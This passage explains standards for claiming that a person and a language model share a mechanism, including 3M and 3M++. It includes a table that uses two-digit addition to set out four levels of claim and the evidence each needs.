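The hardest claim to establish is that a person and a model share a mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a standard for such claims called 3M, or model-to-mechanism mapping, under which a model explains a phenomenon only if its parts correspond to parts of the mechanism that produces it. Cao and Yamins proposed a looser version, 3M++, which allows the correspondence to hold at a more abstract level, so a chip and a brain could share a mechanism in some respects.

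The table uses the addition of two-digit numbers as an example.

| Claim | What it means for addition | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | People and the model give the same sums, including the same wrong ones | Item-by-item agreement on new problems, compared with how well people agree with one another |
| Same computation | Both work out sums, and neither just recalls common ones | Agreement on unusual problems for which rival descriptions of the task predict different answers |
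| Same algorithm | Both carry digits, or both combine an estimate with a last digit | Errors and timing that favour one algorithm over its rivals in both, plus interventions on the steps in the model and the closest available test in people |
| Same mechanism | Parts that do corresponding jobs affect one another in corresponding ways | A map between the parts at a stated level of detail, and similar effects when researchers disrupt corresponding parts |
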